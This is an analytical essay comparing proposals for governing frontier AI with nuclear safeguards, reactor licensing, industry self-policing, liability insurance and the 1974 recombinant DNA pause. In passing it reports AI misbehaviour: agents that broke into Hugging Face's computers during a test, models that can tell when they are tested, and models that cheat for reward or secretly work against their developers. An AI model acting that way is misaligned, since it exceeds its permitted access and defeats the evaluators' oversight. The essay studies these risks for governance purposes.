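The accounting equation works rather well for chips. An inspector could take the number of chips a data centre had in January, add deliveries, subtract those sold or scrapped, and compare the result with a count in December. Nuclear material can stick to pipes, which creates measurement errors that could conceal a theft, but chips can be counted exactly. The accounting could also start at the factory, because a few plants make nearly all advanced AI chips. Comprehensive nuclear safeguards start only after mining and ore processing. Belfield suggests that a register could start with reports from only six companies: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

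The opening stock of AI chips would be difficult to establish, because companies had already bought millions of them before anyone proposed a register, and some had gone to buyers whom export controls were meant to exclude. A state that joined with an undeclared store of chips would resemble Iraq, which ran an undeclared nuclear programme while under IAEA safeguards.

Special features in the chips could help. One way to check a chip's location is to send it a coded challenge and time the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the sender. Chips could also stop working without a regularly renewed licence, or limit how fast they exchange data with other chips, which would make them hard to assemble into a large cluster. These features are much easier to build into new chips than to add to old ones.

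A complete count is enough for plutonium, but safeguards on chips would also require checking what the chips compute, because chips in their declared racks may be used to serve customers or to train a prohibited model.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) examines ways to verify compliance, including taps on the network cables between chips, sensors that estimate how much computing a site is doing, and partial re-execution, in which a verifier repeats a sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the declared result. It also covers whistleblower protection, which is a good idea given how the world learned about Iran's nuclear program. The hard part is learning enough to check the rule without learning the company's secrets.

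In his earlier study, Baker was optimistic about such problems. States would have to reveal where their data centres are, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their nuclear missiles. By his rough calculations, inspections would cost no more money and interrupt work no more than states already accept at nuclear plants. AI inspections have no precedent, but the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones that had none either. He concluded that with enough preparation, each difficulty would become no worse than one that nuclear negotiators had overcome.

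This conclusion is a little too optimistic, because Baker matches each difficulty with a nuclear agreement that faced something similar, but no single agreement had to overcome all of them together. He also says that states care less about AI security than about nuclear security, and would therefore tolerate less inconvenience. Still, his practical advice does not depend on this optimism. He recommends developing inspection methods that protect secrets and starting a small system that can grow if governments become more frightened.

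Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined which parts could start now. She took 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state, looked for an AI equivalent of each, and assessed how feasible it was technically, institutionally and politically, and how soon. She takes no position on whether an IAEA for AI is desirable. Three of her examples show the pattern:

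| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of news, research papers, trade announcements and images | Public database on models, companies and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports beyond what the law requires | Extra disclosures by developers, such as known misuse and results of tests | Medium |
| Itemised list of all nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low |

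The database scores well because nobody needs permission to build one. At the IAEA, software collects new items twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts then confirm or discard them. An independent research group could do much the same for AI. The hardware list scores badly because it requires an authority that can compel companies to submit it.

Krawec's recommendations are sensible, but the tools that are easy to copy are the least useful on their own. The IAEA uses its database as a third source to compare with declarations and inspection results. Without declarations or inspections, a database is closer to good journalism. It would be worth having and might give the first hint of an undeclared data centre, but a government would be unwise to restrain its own developers based on it alone.

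### A significant quantity of chips

An agency that counted chips would need a threshold like the 8 kg for plutonium, set at the smallest number of chips that could be used to do something dangerous. The usual starting point is a training run of 10^26 FLOP. This was the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses the same figure.

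Suppose that each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, which is realistic for the chips of 2023. Then the run takes

*10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,*

or about 2.9 million chip-days. Spread over 90 days, that is about 32,000 chips. With cooling and the rest of the servers, they would draw very roughly 45 megawatts. An inspector could hardly miss them.

But training methods improve. If they become three times as efficient every year, the same capability takes a ninth of the compute after two years, or about 3,600 chips for 90 days. Those chips would draw about 5 megawatts, which is ordinary for an industrial building. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink this way. The official figure of 8 kg may be too high, as critics say, but the amount needed will not fall ninefold, to under 1 kg, in two years.

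Published estimates of the rate vary widely. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition model had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. For language models, the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or nearly three times a year, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every five months is a gain of slightly more than five times a year. The table shows the effect of these different rates, assuming the same chips and a 90-day run throughout.

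| Efficiency gain per year | Chips needed now | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 32,000 | 11,000 | 3,800 |
| 3 times | 32,000 | 3,600 | 400 |
| 5 times | 32,000 | 1,300 | 50 |

The last column probably overstates the fall in the number of chips needed. In 2025 Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that much of the measured progress came from methods that help mainly at large scale, so small operators gain less than the averages suggest. Planning should therefore not assume that 50 chips will be enough. But even at the slowest rate, a run that once needed a conspicuous data centre would need a fairly ordinary one within four years, and the table leaves out improvements in the chips themselves.

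This also weakens one of Belfield's better points. He notes that chips, unlike plutonium, are hard to stockpile because newer ones soon make them obsolete, so a country cut off from supply quickly falls behind. But even as it falls behind the leaders, the country can use its existing chips to train more dangerous models as training methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year, the 32,000 chips it already has can in two years train a model that would take nine times as many today.

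The usual answer is to move the threshold, but Belfield and Baker would move it in opposite directions. Belfield wants it to rise so that it continues to cover only a few companies at the frontier. Baker wants it to keep covering high-risk development as algorithms improve, which would mean lowering it for any given danger. Both positions are reasonable, but raising the threshold would end controls on models that may still be able to help someone make a weapon. Lowering it would extend inspections to universities and ordinary businesses, so the argument that only a few giant companies would notice them would no longer hold.

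The best defence of a rising threshold is that it gives people time to prepare. The leading developers reach each dangerous ability first, perhaps a few years before it becomes cheap. If a frontier model turns out to be good at finding software flaws, for example, defenders can use it to fix the flaws before criminals can afford to train an equivalent. This delay is useful, but nuclear safeguards are supposed to prevent anyone new from getting the bomb indefinitely.

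Random checks would remain practical even if training runs used far fewer chips. If 32,000 chips on a register of a million are not where they should be, 71 random checks have a 90 per cent chance of detecting at least one missing chip. If 3,600 are missing, the same chance requires about 640 checks. Counting registered chips would therefore remain affordable. It would be expensive to find chips that were never registered and to find out what the registered ones are being used for.

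### Copied weights, hidden runs and ordinary uses

An inventory can reveal that 8 kg of plutonium has been stolen, but not that a model's weights have been copied, because the original stays in place. The best response to this problem is for inspectors to concentrate on training, before there are weights to copy, and for developers to guard the weights afterwards. Belfield cites a RAND scale of five security levels. In 2024 no company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal syndicates or a disloyal employee.

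Chips also don't emit radiation. Inspectors in Iran could still find uranium particles after the work had stopped, but a company that moves its files and wipes its disks may leave no physical trace. A large data centre is easy to see during a training run, though, because it needs a power connection, cooling equipment and many deliveries. Krawec suggests using thermal satellite images to estimate a site's energy use. This would work well for a gigawatt site but badly for the 5-megawatt building in the example. It would also work badly if developers learned to spread one training run across many small sites, which Belfield concedes would undermine his proposals.

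Like chips, uranium has many ordinary uses, which people who object to chip safeguards on those grounds sometimes forget. The important difference is how quickly each can be diverted. Uranium in power-station fuel is 3 to 12 months away from being part of a bomb, which is why a yearly inspection is useful. An operator can switch a chip from answering customers' questions to a forbidden training run in minutes.

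The time a run takes to finish could serve as the detection time. A monthly inspector would have two or three chances to notice a run on 32,000 chips, but an operator with 320,000 chips could finish in nine days, about as long as it takes to convert plutonium metal. The companies that most need watching are those that could finish soonest, so occasional visits would not be enough. Inspectors would need equipment that monitored the site continuously, and the operator would have to trust that it would not be used to steal secrets.

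Training is also only part of what makes a model dangerous. A developer can get better results from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each problem or by running thousands of copies together, and a limit on training covers neither. Advocates can reply that running a model on that scale also takes a lot of chips, so a register would still show who is able to do it. Restricting it would be harder, because AI companies routinely run models at large scale for customers, and an agency that treated every large operation as suspect would be overwhelmed. Checks on who is renting the computing power may be more practical.

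### Whom an agency would have to inspect

NPT safeguards were never meant to restrain the countries that already had nuclear weapons. In AI, the most capable models come from the United States and China, so an agency like the IAEA would have its strongest powers over the states that matter least at present. Belfield expects the agency he proposes to consist of American allies, without China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to American chip controls, and fear of espionage. It could then stop the United Arab Emirates from becoming a haven for careless developers, but it could not reassure the United States and China about each other.

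The export controls that Belfield's proposal builds on have the same limitation. The United States introduced them in October 2022 to prevent China from buying or making advanced AI chips, and several allies later joined. Belfield describes his proposed agreement as an improvement for China, since it would offer a way to regain access in return for verified good behaviour. He also wrote in 2024 that the controls had enough support in both American parties to continue for the foreseeable future, and that smuggling was fairly minor. Both assumptions now look doubtful. Large-scale smuggling has since been reported, and in December 2025 President Trump said that NVIDIA could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Access to chips can be a reward for accepting inspections only if China can't buy them without being inspected.

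If the scheme worked, it would have one advantage over the nuclear system: suppliers could punish a violator by ending its chip deliveries, without asking the Security Council. This matters because stronger inspection rights do not solve the problem of enforcement. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has the formal right to inspect a suspected site at 12 hours' notice. It found Syria in violation in 2021 and suspended some of Syria's rights, but Wasil notes that Russia's support for Syria blocked stricter measures in the Security Council. However, ending chip deliveries would not affect a model the violator had already trained, and it would hardly work against the country that designs the chips.

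For the United States and China, a better nuclear precedent is probably the series of missile treaties between Washington and Moscow. Each side declared where its missiles were, inspected the other's declared sites a limited number of times a year, and used satellites to look for anything undeclared. Baker found only one allegation of serious secret cheating under the three treaties with the most thorough inspections. The United States accused Russia of developing a missile that one of the treaties banned, and eventually left that treaty.

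An AI version would need Chinese inspectors in American data centres and American inspectors in Chinese ones, but not a new UN agency. The data centres would mostly belong to private companies, which have many secrets to keep from each other. The Soviet Union refused inspections in the first missile agreements of 1972 because it feared espionage, and did not accept them for missiles until 1987. If efficiency tripled every year, then after a similar 15-year delay, the work done by the 32,000 chips in the example would need less than one.

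## Reactor licensing, inspection and liability

Governments don't need a treaty to regulate companies within their borders. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides who may build and run a power reactor, and it can order a plant to shut down. The NRC is mainly concerned with accidents, whereas IAEA inspectors look for missing nuclear material. Hatz found that scholars writing about AI began drawing on this part of nuclear law fairly recently, and that those who do are optimistic about how much of it can be adapted.

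### The licence and the burden of proof

A company that wants to run a reactor bears the burden of persuading the Commission that the plant will be safe. The applicant submits a safety analysis report, which describes the site, the design and the accidents the plant should withstand, with calculations of what would happen in each. The Commission's engineers question the report and check some of the calculations themselves. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing one design for this review.

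Belfield's plan would place a similar burden on AI developers by making them justify very large training runs, and regulators might eventually have to approve each run before it starts. US senators discussed a weaker requirement in September 2026. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, though nobody had settled what "reasonable" meant.

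Reactor designers assume that any single protection may fail, so they put several in a row, an approach called defence in depth. Metal tubes enclose the fuel, a thick steel vessel encloses the tubes, and a concrete building encloses the vessel. The fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so the plant also has several separate ways to cool it.

AI companies have adopted the phrase "defense in depth." OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, uses it to describe protections across a model's life. OpenAI contains models in isolated computing environments during research, tests and monitors them while its own staff use them, and adds safeguards against misuse when it releases them. How much protection multiple layers add depends on whether they fail independently, and reactor engineers have a method for estimating whether they do.

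### Calculating the chance of core damage

In probabilistic risk assessment, analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, and work out which safety systems would have to fail before the reactor fuel overheated. For each system they draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces its failure to failed parts and human mistakes. For example, emergency power fails if both generators fail, and a generator fails if it has no fuel, its starter battery is dead, or a mechanic left a valve closed.

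Suppose that a plant loses its outside electricity once in 25 years, or 0.04 times a year. Each of its two diesel generators fails 2 per cent of the time. A steam-driven pump can cool the fuel without them, but one time in ten it stops before the power returns. If these failures are independent, this sequence damages the core with a frequency of

*0.04 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0000016 a year,*

or about once in 600,000 years. But the generators may share a weakness. If one generator failure in 20 has a cause that disables both, the chance of losing both rises from 0.0004 to about 0.0014, and the sequence becomes more than three times as frequent. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded nearly all the generators at once.

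A full assessment adds up the frequencies of thousands of such sequences to get the plant's core damage frequency. The Commission compares this with safety goals it adopted in 1986. Under these goals, living near a reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a person's risk of accidental death or to their risk of dying from cancer. Because these risks are hard to calculate, the Commission's staff use a simpler benchmark of one core damage event per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

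The United States has 94 power reactors. If all of them only just met the benchmark, the expected number of events would be

*94 × 1/10,000 = 0.0094 a year,*

or one in about 106 years. The chance of at least one in 40 years would be 31 per cent. That would not necessarily be a public disaster. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, but the containment building held and people nearby received very little radiation.

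### The data behind the estimate

Accident history alone could not show that reactors meet the benchmark. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000, the industry would need about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, which would take 94 reactors roughly 320 years. The world has accumulated about 20,000 reactor-years. Five cores melted in that time, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, a rate of one per 4,000 reactor-years. That rate is worse than the benchmark, but it includes Chernobyl, whose Soviet design American regulators would not have licensed.

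The estimate therefore depends on data about parts. If American plants had 200 emergency generators and tested each one monthly, they would record 2,400 starts a year. At a 2 per cent failure rate, about 48 starts would fail, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 30 per cent after one year. Pumps and valves provide similar records.

The first big assessment of reactor risk, a 1975 US government study, was overconfident. It estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. Reviewers concluded that the study had understated its uncertainty, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, Three Mile Island lost cooling water through a stuck valve, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency water supply. The study had identified small leaks and human error as leading dangers, and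 this list of weak points was much more useful than its estimate of how often cores would melt.

Nobody can divide a frontier model's billions of weights into components and say how often each one fails. All copies of a model share the same flaws, so using one copy to monitor another is a little like backing up a generator with a second one that has the same faulty starter. The events that start a failure also differ, because someone who wants help with a weapon can keep rephrasing the request until the model complies, whereas a storm does not target a reactor's weakest generator.

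Developers can count how often a model fails in tests, but rare failures may not show up. If 3,000 test requests produce no dangerous answer, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, a million requests from users would produce about 1,000 dangerous answers. This estimate assumes that users ask the same kinds of things as the testers. Alex Mallen of the research group Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that test results are informative about other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that results vary more when researchers test several interacting AI systems instead of one model.

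Some models can also tell when someone is testing them. A diesel generator doesn't start more reliably because an inspector is watching.

Regulators can license a technology without knowing its failure rates. American regulators licensed reactors for almost two decades before anyone completed a full probabilistic assessment of their risk. They listed serious accidents and required each plant to withstand them with generous margins. An AI regulator could similarly require certain safeguards without calculating the remaining risk. But the early reactor engineers understood the physics well enough to write a fairly good list of accidents, while AI developers keep being surprised by what their models do.

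### Thresholds and safety cases for AI

A risk threshold is the most direct copy of the Commission's goals. A government might require, for example, that the yearly chance of an AI model causing 1,000 deaths stay below one in 10,000. In 2024 Leonie Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI recommended that companies define such thresholds but not yet rely on them for individual decisions, because risk estimates are too unreliable. They suggested using the thresholds mainly to decide which abilities in a model should trigger stronger safeguards. This is sensible, though experts must still judge how much risk each ability adds.

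In December 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide thresholds that developers could pass only after showing adequate safeguards (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). It suggested deciding when a model has reached a threshold partly by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, but did not specify the level. Perplexity measures ability, so it resembles a reactor's power rating more than its core damage frequency.

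In 2025, Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues published a version of nuclear risk assessment adapted for AI. Assessors trace paths from a feature of a system to harm in society, then estimate how likely and how severe each harm is and record their reasons. This makes disagreements easier to find. But AI assessors usually have to guess the likelihoods, because they lack data like the pump failure rates that nuclear analysts can look up.

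A safety case can combine numbers with other kinds of evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain's nuclear regulator requires one, and the American equivalent is the safety analysis report. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use them to explain why a model is safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic published sketches of safety cases in 2024 and said that each would ideally end with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. It also said that a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably infeasible.

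OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. It describes full safety cases as still an "aspirational north star", because new abilities bring complex behaviour that is hard to analyse as rigorously as an aircraft or a reactor.

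The guidelines contain some good engineering. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, OpenAI wants developers to avoid rewarding models for cheating, to attack their own containment systems to find gaps, and to keep records that AI agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step human direction, cannot alter. The Chinese technology site IT之家 adds in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* ("OpenAI proposes safety guidelines for frontier AI training") that several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

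However, all of these reviewers work for the developer. A reactor operator also writes its own safety analysis, but people outside the company decide whether it is good enough. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's release or the developer's internal use of it.

Safety cases can fail badly when everyone involved expects to find the system safe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its recent safety case had missed the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. An AI company that has spent heavily on training a model has an even stronger reason to conclude that the model is safe.

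### Resident inspectors and embedded evaluators

As well as reviewing paperwork, the Commission stations resident inspectors at plants. It began doing so in the late 1970s and extended the programme to every site after Three Mile Island. The inspectors walk through the plant, read the logs, watch tests and attend planning meetings. The operator must let them in without notice. The Commission moves them after seven years at most, so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect.

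Resident inspectors can still miss problems, and their superiors can hesitate to act. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor vessel's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of 2001, but then accepted the operator's request for more time. The Commission's inspector general found that concern about the operator's costs had strongly influenced this decision.

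*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes federal examiners inside leading AI companies, modelled on those at nuclear plants and big banks. The examiners would have full access to models and facilities. Government agencies would first define AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities.

Outside inspection of AI companies is so far private and voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. The pledges followed several incidents. In the best known, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

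In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started such work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the main terms. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, including Apollo Research, which looks for models that secretly work against their developers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describe the limits on that work.

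| | NRC resident inspectors | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Usually two or more per site | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Who selects them | The Commission | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Access | Whatever they need for safety inspections, by law | About the same as Anthropic's risk staff, but no customer data, legal advice or model architecture | Selected models, data and records; OpenAI chooses which staff they may interview |
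| Publication | The Commission publishes inspection reports, with exceptions for security | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Power to stop work | The Commission can order a shutdown | No legal power | No legal power |

The Anthropic arrangement is clearly stronger than OpenAI's, which thezvi concludes does not meet the September pledge. An especially awkward restriction bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so, so readers at least know that something is missing.

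Anthropic prefers a comparison with banking, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move in at Anthropic"). A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it. Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight most important banking groups, and the law backed their requests for information.

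Another worry is that evaluators may be paid by the companies they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The Commission also gets most of its money from the industry it inspects, but Congress requires the fees, and an operator that dislikes its inspector cannot hire a different one.

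Resident inspectors can also compare the plant with a detailed licence. METR has no equivalent, so it can report that a practice seems risky but often cannot say that the company has broken a rule. Illinois has gone beyond voluntary access with Senate Bill 315, which requires audits of frontier developers by law, so a company cannot end an audit because the findings are embarrassing. An audit is still weaker than a licence, since a bad report does not by itself stop a model. Congress may also override such laws. Reuters reported that the September talks included a proposal to block states from enforcing their own rules on certain AI risks.

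### Industry self-policing and the White House accord

Both the government and the nuclear industry inspect nuclear plants. Nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. INPO's teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The reports stay confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premium.

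The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably contributed to some of the decline, but the Commission also became stricter in those years, so the two effects are hard to separate.

Events at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggest that INPO and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission needed each other. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In 1987 the Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a harsh assessment of the company's management, and its top executives soon left. INPO had detailed knowledge and standing among its peers, but the board acted only after the Commission had closed the plant.

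The closest thing to this in AI is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA. According to NPR, the companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, but it has had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four evaluators.

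The accord is much weaker than INPO because each company picks its own evaluators and no common body grades them all. AI companies would also find it harder to create a body like INPO. Most electric utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies, so a utility in Ohio lost nothing by helping one in Georgia. AI companies compete for the same customers, and sharing information about a safety problem may show rivals how a company trains its models. Still, AI companies have some of the same motives as the utilities, because a disaster at one laboratory would probably bring strict rules for all.

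A regulator with the power to stop work could supply what Peach Bottom's managers needed. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the government license independent assessors. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could also suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". On OpenAI's behalf, Lehane (2026) also called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. The British government's AI Security Institute offers to help write shared standards in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), but does not seek to impose them.

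### Who pays for a catastrophe

A reactor accident could cost far more than its operator owns. Once the operator is bankrupt, further damage costs it nothing, so the fear of lawsuits gives it too little reason to prevent the worst accidents. The more immediate problem in 1957 was that private insurers would cover only about $60 million per plant, and manufacturers refused to build reactors without better protection. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act.

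Under the current Price-Anderson Act, operators buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site from the American Nuclear Insurers pool. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large power reactors share the excess, up to roughly $158 million per reactor. In a $5 billion accident, insurance would pay the first $500 million and each of the 94 reactors would owe about $48 million. The system can pay roughly $16 billion, after which Congress decides what to do. Victims of a serious accident don't have to prove that anyone was careless, and their claims go to the operator's insurance even if a supplier was at fault.

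Reddy argues in a blog essay that this made the industry safer, because every operator has a financial interest in its neighbours' safety and the insurers send their own engineers to inspect plants. Critics consider the Act a subsidy because operators pay nothing for damage above the limit. Both points have merit. No accident in the United States has reached the limit, and insurers paid about $70 million after Three Mile Island, but Fukushima has cost Japan well over $100 billion.

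Cristian Trout proposed a similar liability scheme for AI in 2024, covering events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Frontier developers would be strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Claims would go only to the developer, not to its suppliers or customers, and its liability would be capped. Developers would have to buy insurance. Trout expects insurers to study the causes of disasters, monitor their clients and lobby for stricter rules, and regards the scheme as an addition to regulation.

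Insurers do not seem eager to cover AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes them as poised to exclude some or all uses of AI from ordinary business policies because the risks are too broad and obscure to price. Reddy adds that reactor designs were fairly stable and past incidents helped insurers calibrate their models, whereas AI systems change quickly and have no record of catastrophes.

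Nuclear insurers had no record of catastrophes in 1957 either, which weakens this objection. They insured small amounts at first, pooled the risk and left the rest to the government. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds as another source of money. Investors would receive regular payments but lose some or all of their investment if a defined AI disaster occurred. Regulators could make such cover a condition of a licence. The bonds' price would give the public a rough measure of the risk, although investors have no better data than insurers do.

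Advanced AI has few developers, so a liability pool would need a much larger contribution from each one than the nuclear industry's pool does. If five developers each owed $158 million, as reactor owners do, their pool would total about $790 million. To match the nuclear system's $16 billion, each would have to promise about $3.2 billion.

Proving who caused the harm is a harder obstacle. Radiation from a damaged reactor can be traced to one plant. If a terrorist used an AI model's advice along with textbooks and a laboratory, a court would have to decide how much the advice contributed. With an open-weight model, someone else may also have removed the safeguards. Trout's plan could make the original developer liable anyway, which would discourage developers from releasing open weights. Some people would see that as a benefit, while others would see it as the plan's main drawback.

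For now, liability for AI harms has to be settled through ordinary lawsuits. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

### Did regulation make nuclear power too expensive?

Critics of the Commission argue that it made reactors so costly that Americans kept burning coal. Coal causes roughly 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power causes about 0.03, even counting Chernobyl and Fukushima. People blame a regulator for a reactor accident but not for the pollution from a coal plant that stayed open. An AI regulator would have a similar bias toward caution, since few people would notice if a medicine arrived late because the regulator had not yet licensed the model that might have found it.

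Jessica Lovering and colleagues showed in 2016 that the cost of building American reactors rose several times over from the late 1960s, and was highest for plants under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. Changing safety rules forced some builders to redo finished work. Costs fell in South Korea, which built standard designs repeatedly.

Regulation caused only part of the rise in reactor construction costs. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that more than half of the American increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering and the supervision of workers. Safety rules create some of that work, so regulation's share is hard to separate. The study also found that safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost about $35 billion instead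 of the planned $14 billion and finished seven years late. Their builders started with incomplete drawings, and the main contractor went bankrupt.

President Trump sided with the critics in May 2025. He ordered the Commission to decide on new reactor licences within 18 months, to reconsider its strict approach to low doses of radiation, and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. In June 2025 he dismissed one of the commissioners. Faster reviews are possible. In December 2025 the Commission's staff finished the safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months, rather than the 27 originally scheduled. Opponents, including former heads of the Commission, fear that political pressure will make it less willing to refuse licences. It is too early to know whether they are right, because construction has begun on very few of the reactors approved under the new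 policy.

Even the faster schedule would be too slow for AI. A reactor can run for 60 years or more after an 18-month review, but a frontier model would be out of date before its review ended. Belfield expects the burden on developers to be small because they already assess risks when they plan a training run. This may be true of the paperwork, but a company could lose its lead if a review delayed it by months. A nuclear regulator can also approve one design and let companies build it many times, while every frontier model is a new design.

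Licensing the developer would avoid much of this delay. Reddy points out that nuclear regulation applies to licensed operators, and suggests that AI rules should likewise apply to companies and their overall practices. Inspectors could continuously check a company's security, monitoring and testing, and delay a model only when they found a serious problem.

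## The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA and calls to pause AI

No agency licensed genetic engineering in 1974, so the scientists who had invented it asked one another to stop. Most of the deferred experiments could resume about seven months later, under precautions the scientists had drafted themselves. Campaigners have asked AI developers for a similar pause since 2023, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own training.

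### The letter

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different sources, often different species. To copy it, they usually put it into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut and can swap genes with microbes that cause disease. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had given up a plan to insert DNA from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, but other scientists were soon requesting plasmids, small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria, for the same kind of experiment. Berg recalled in Time's *Doomsday* that he was "really shocked" by the requests.

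In July 1974, a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by Berg published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The committee asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria, which might increase the incidence of cancer. The committee advised care, but not a halt, with other animal DNA. It admitted that it was acting on potential rather than demonstrated risk, and that some worthwhile research might never happen.

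The pause would last until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and resolved some of the open questions. This condition was vague, but the committee called for an international meeting in early 1975, where participants could decide whether it had been met. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to study the hazards and write guidelines.

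Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as the first in the history of science and as universally observed. Vermeer takes the same claim from Berg's 2008 account. Nobody inspected the laboratories, so the claim of universal observance rests on the lack of reported breaches.

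### Asilomar and the federal guidelines

About 140 people met at Asilomar in February 1975, mostly scientists but also lawyers, journalists and government officials. The participants, including a Soviet delegation of five, agreed that most of the work should go ahead with precautions that matched the estimated risk. The precautions would start strict and change as researchers learned more. The idea of matching precautions to risk later shaped the graded safety levels of biological laboratories.

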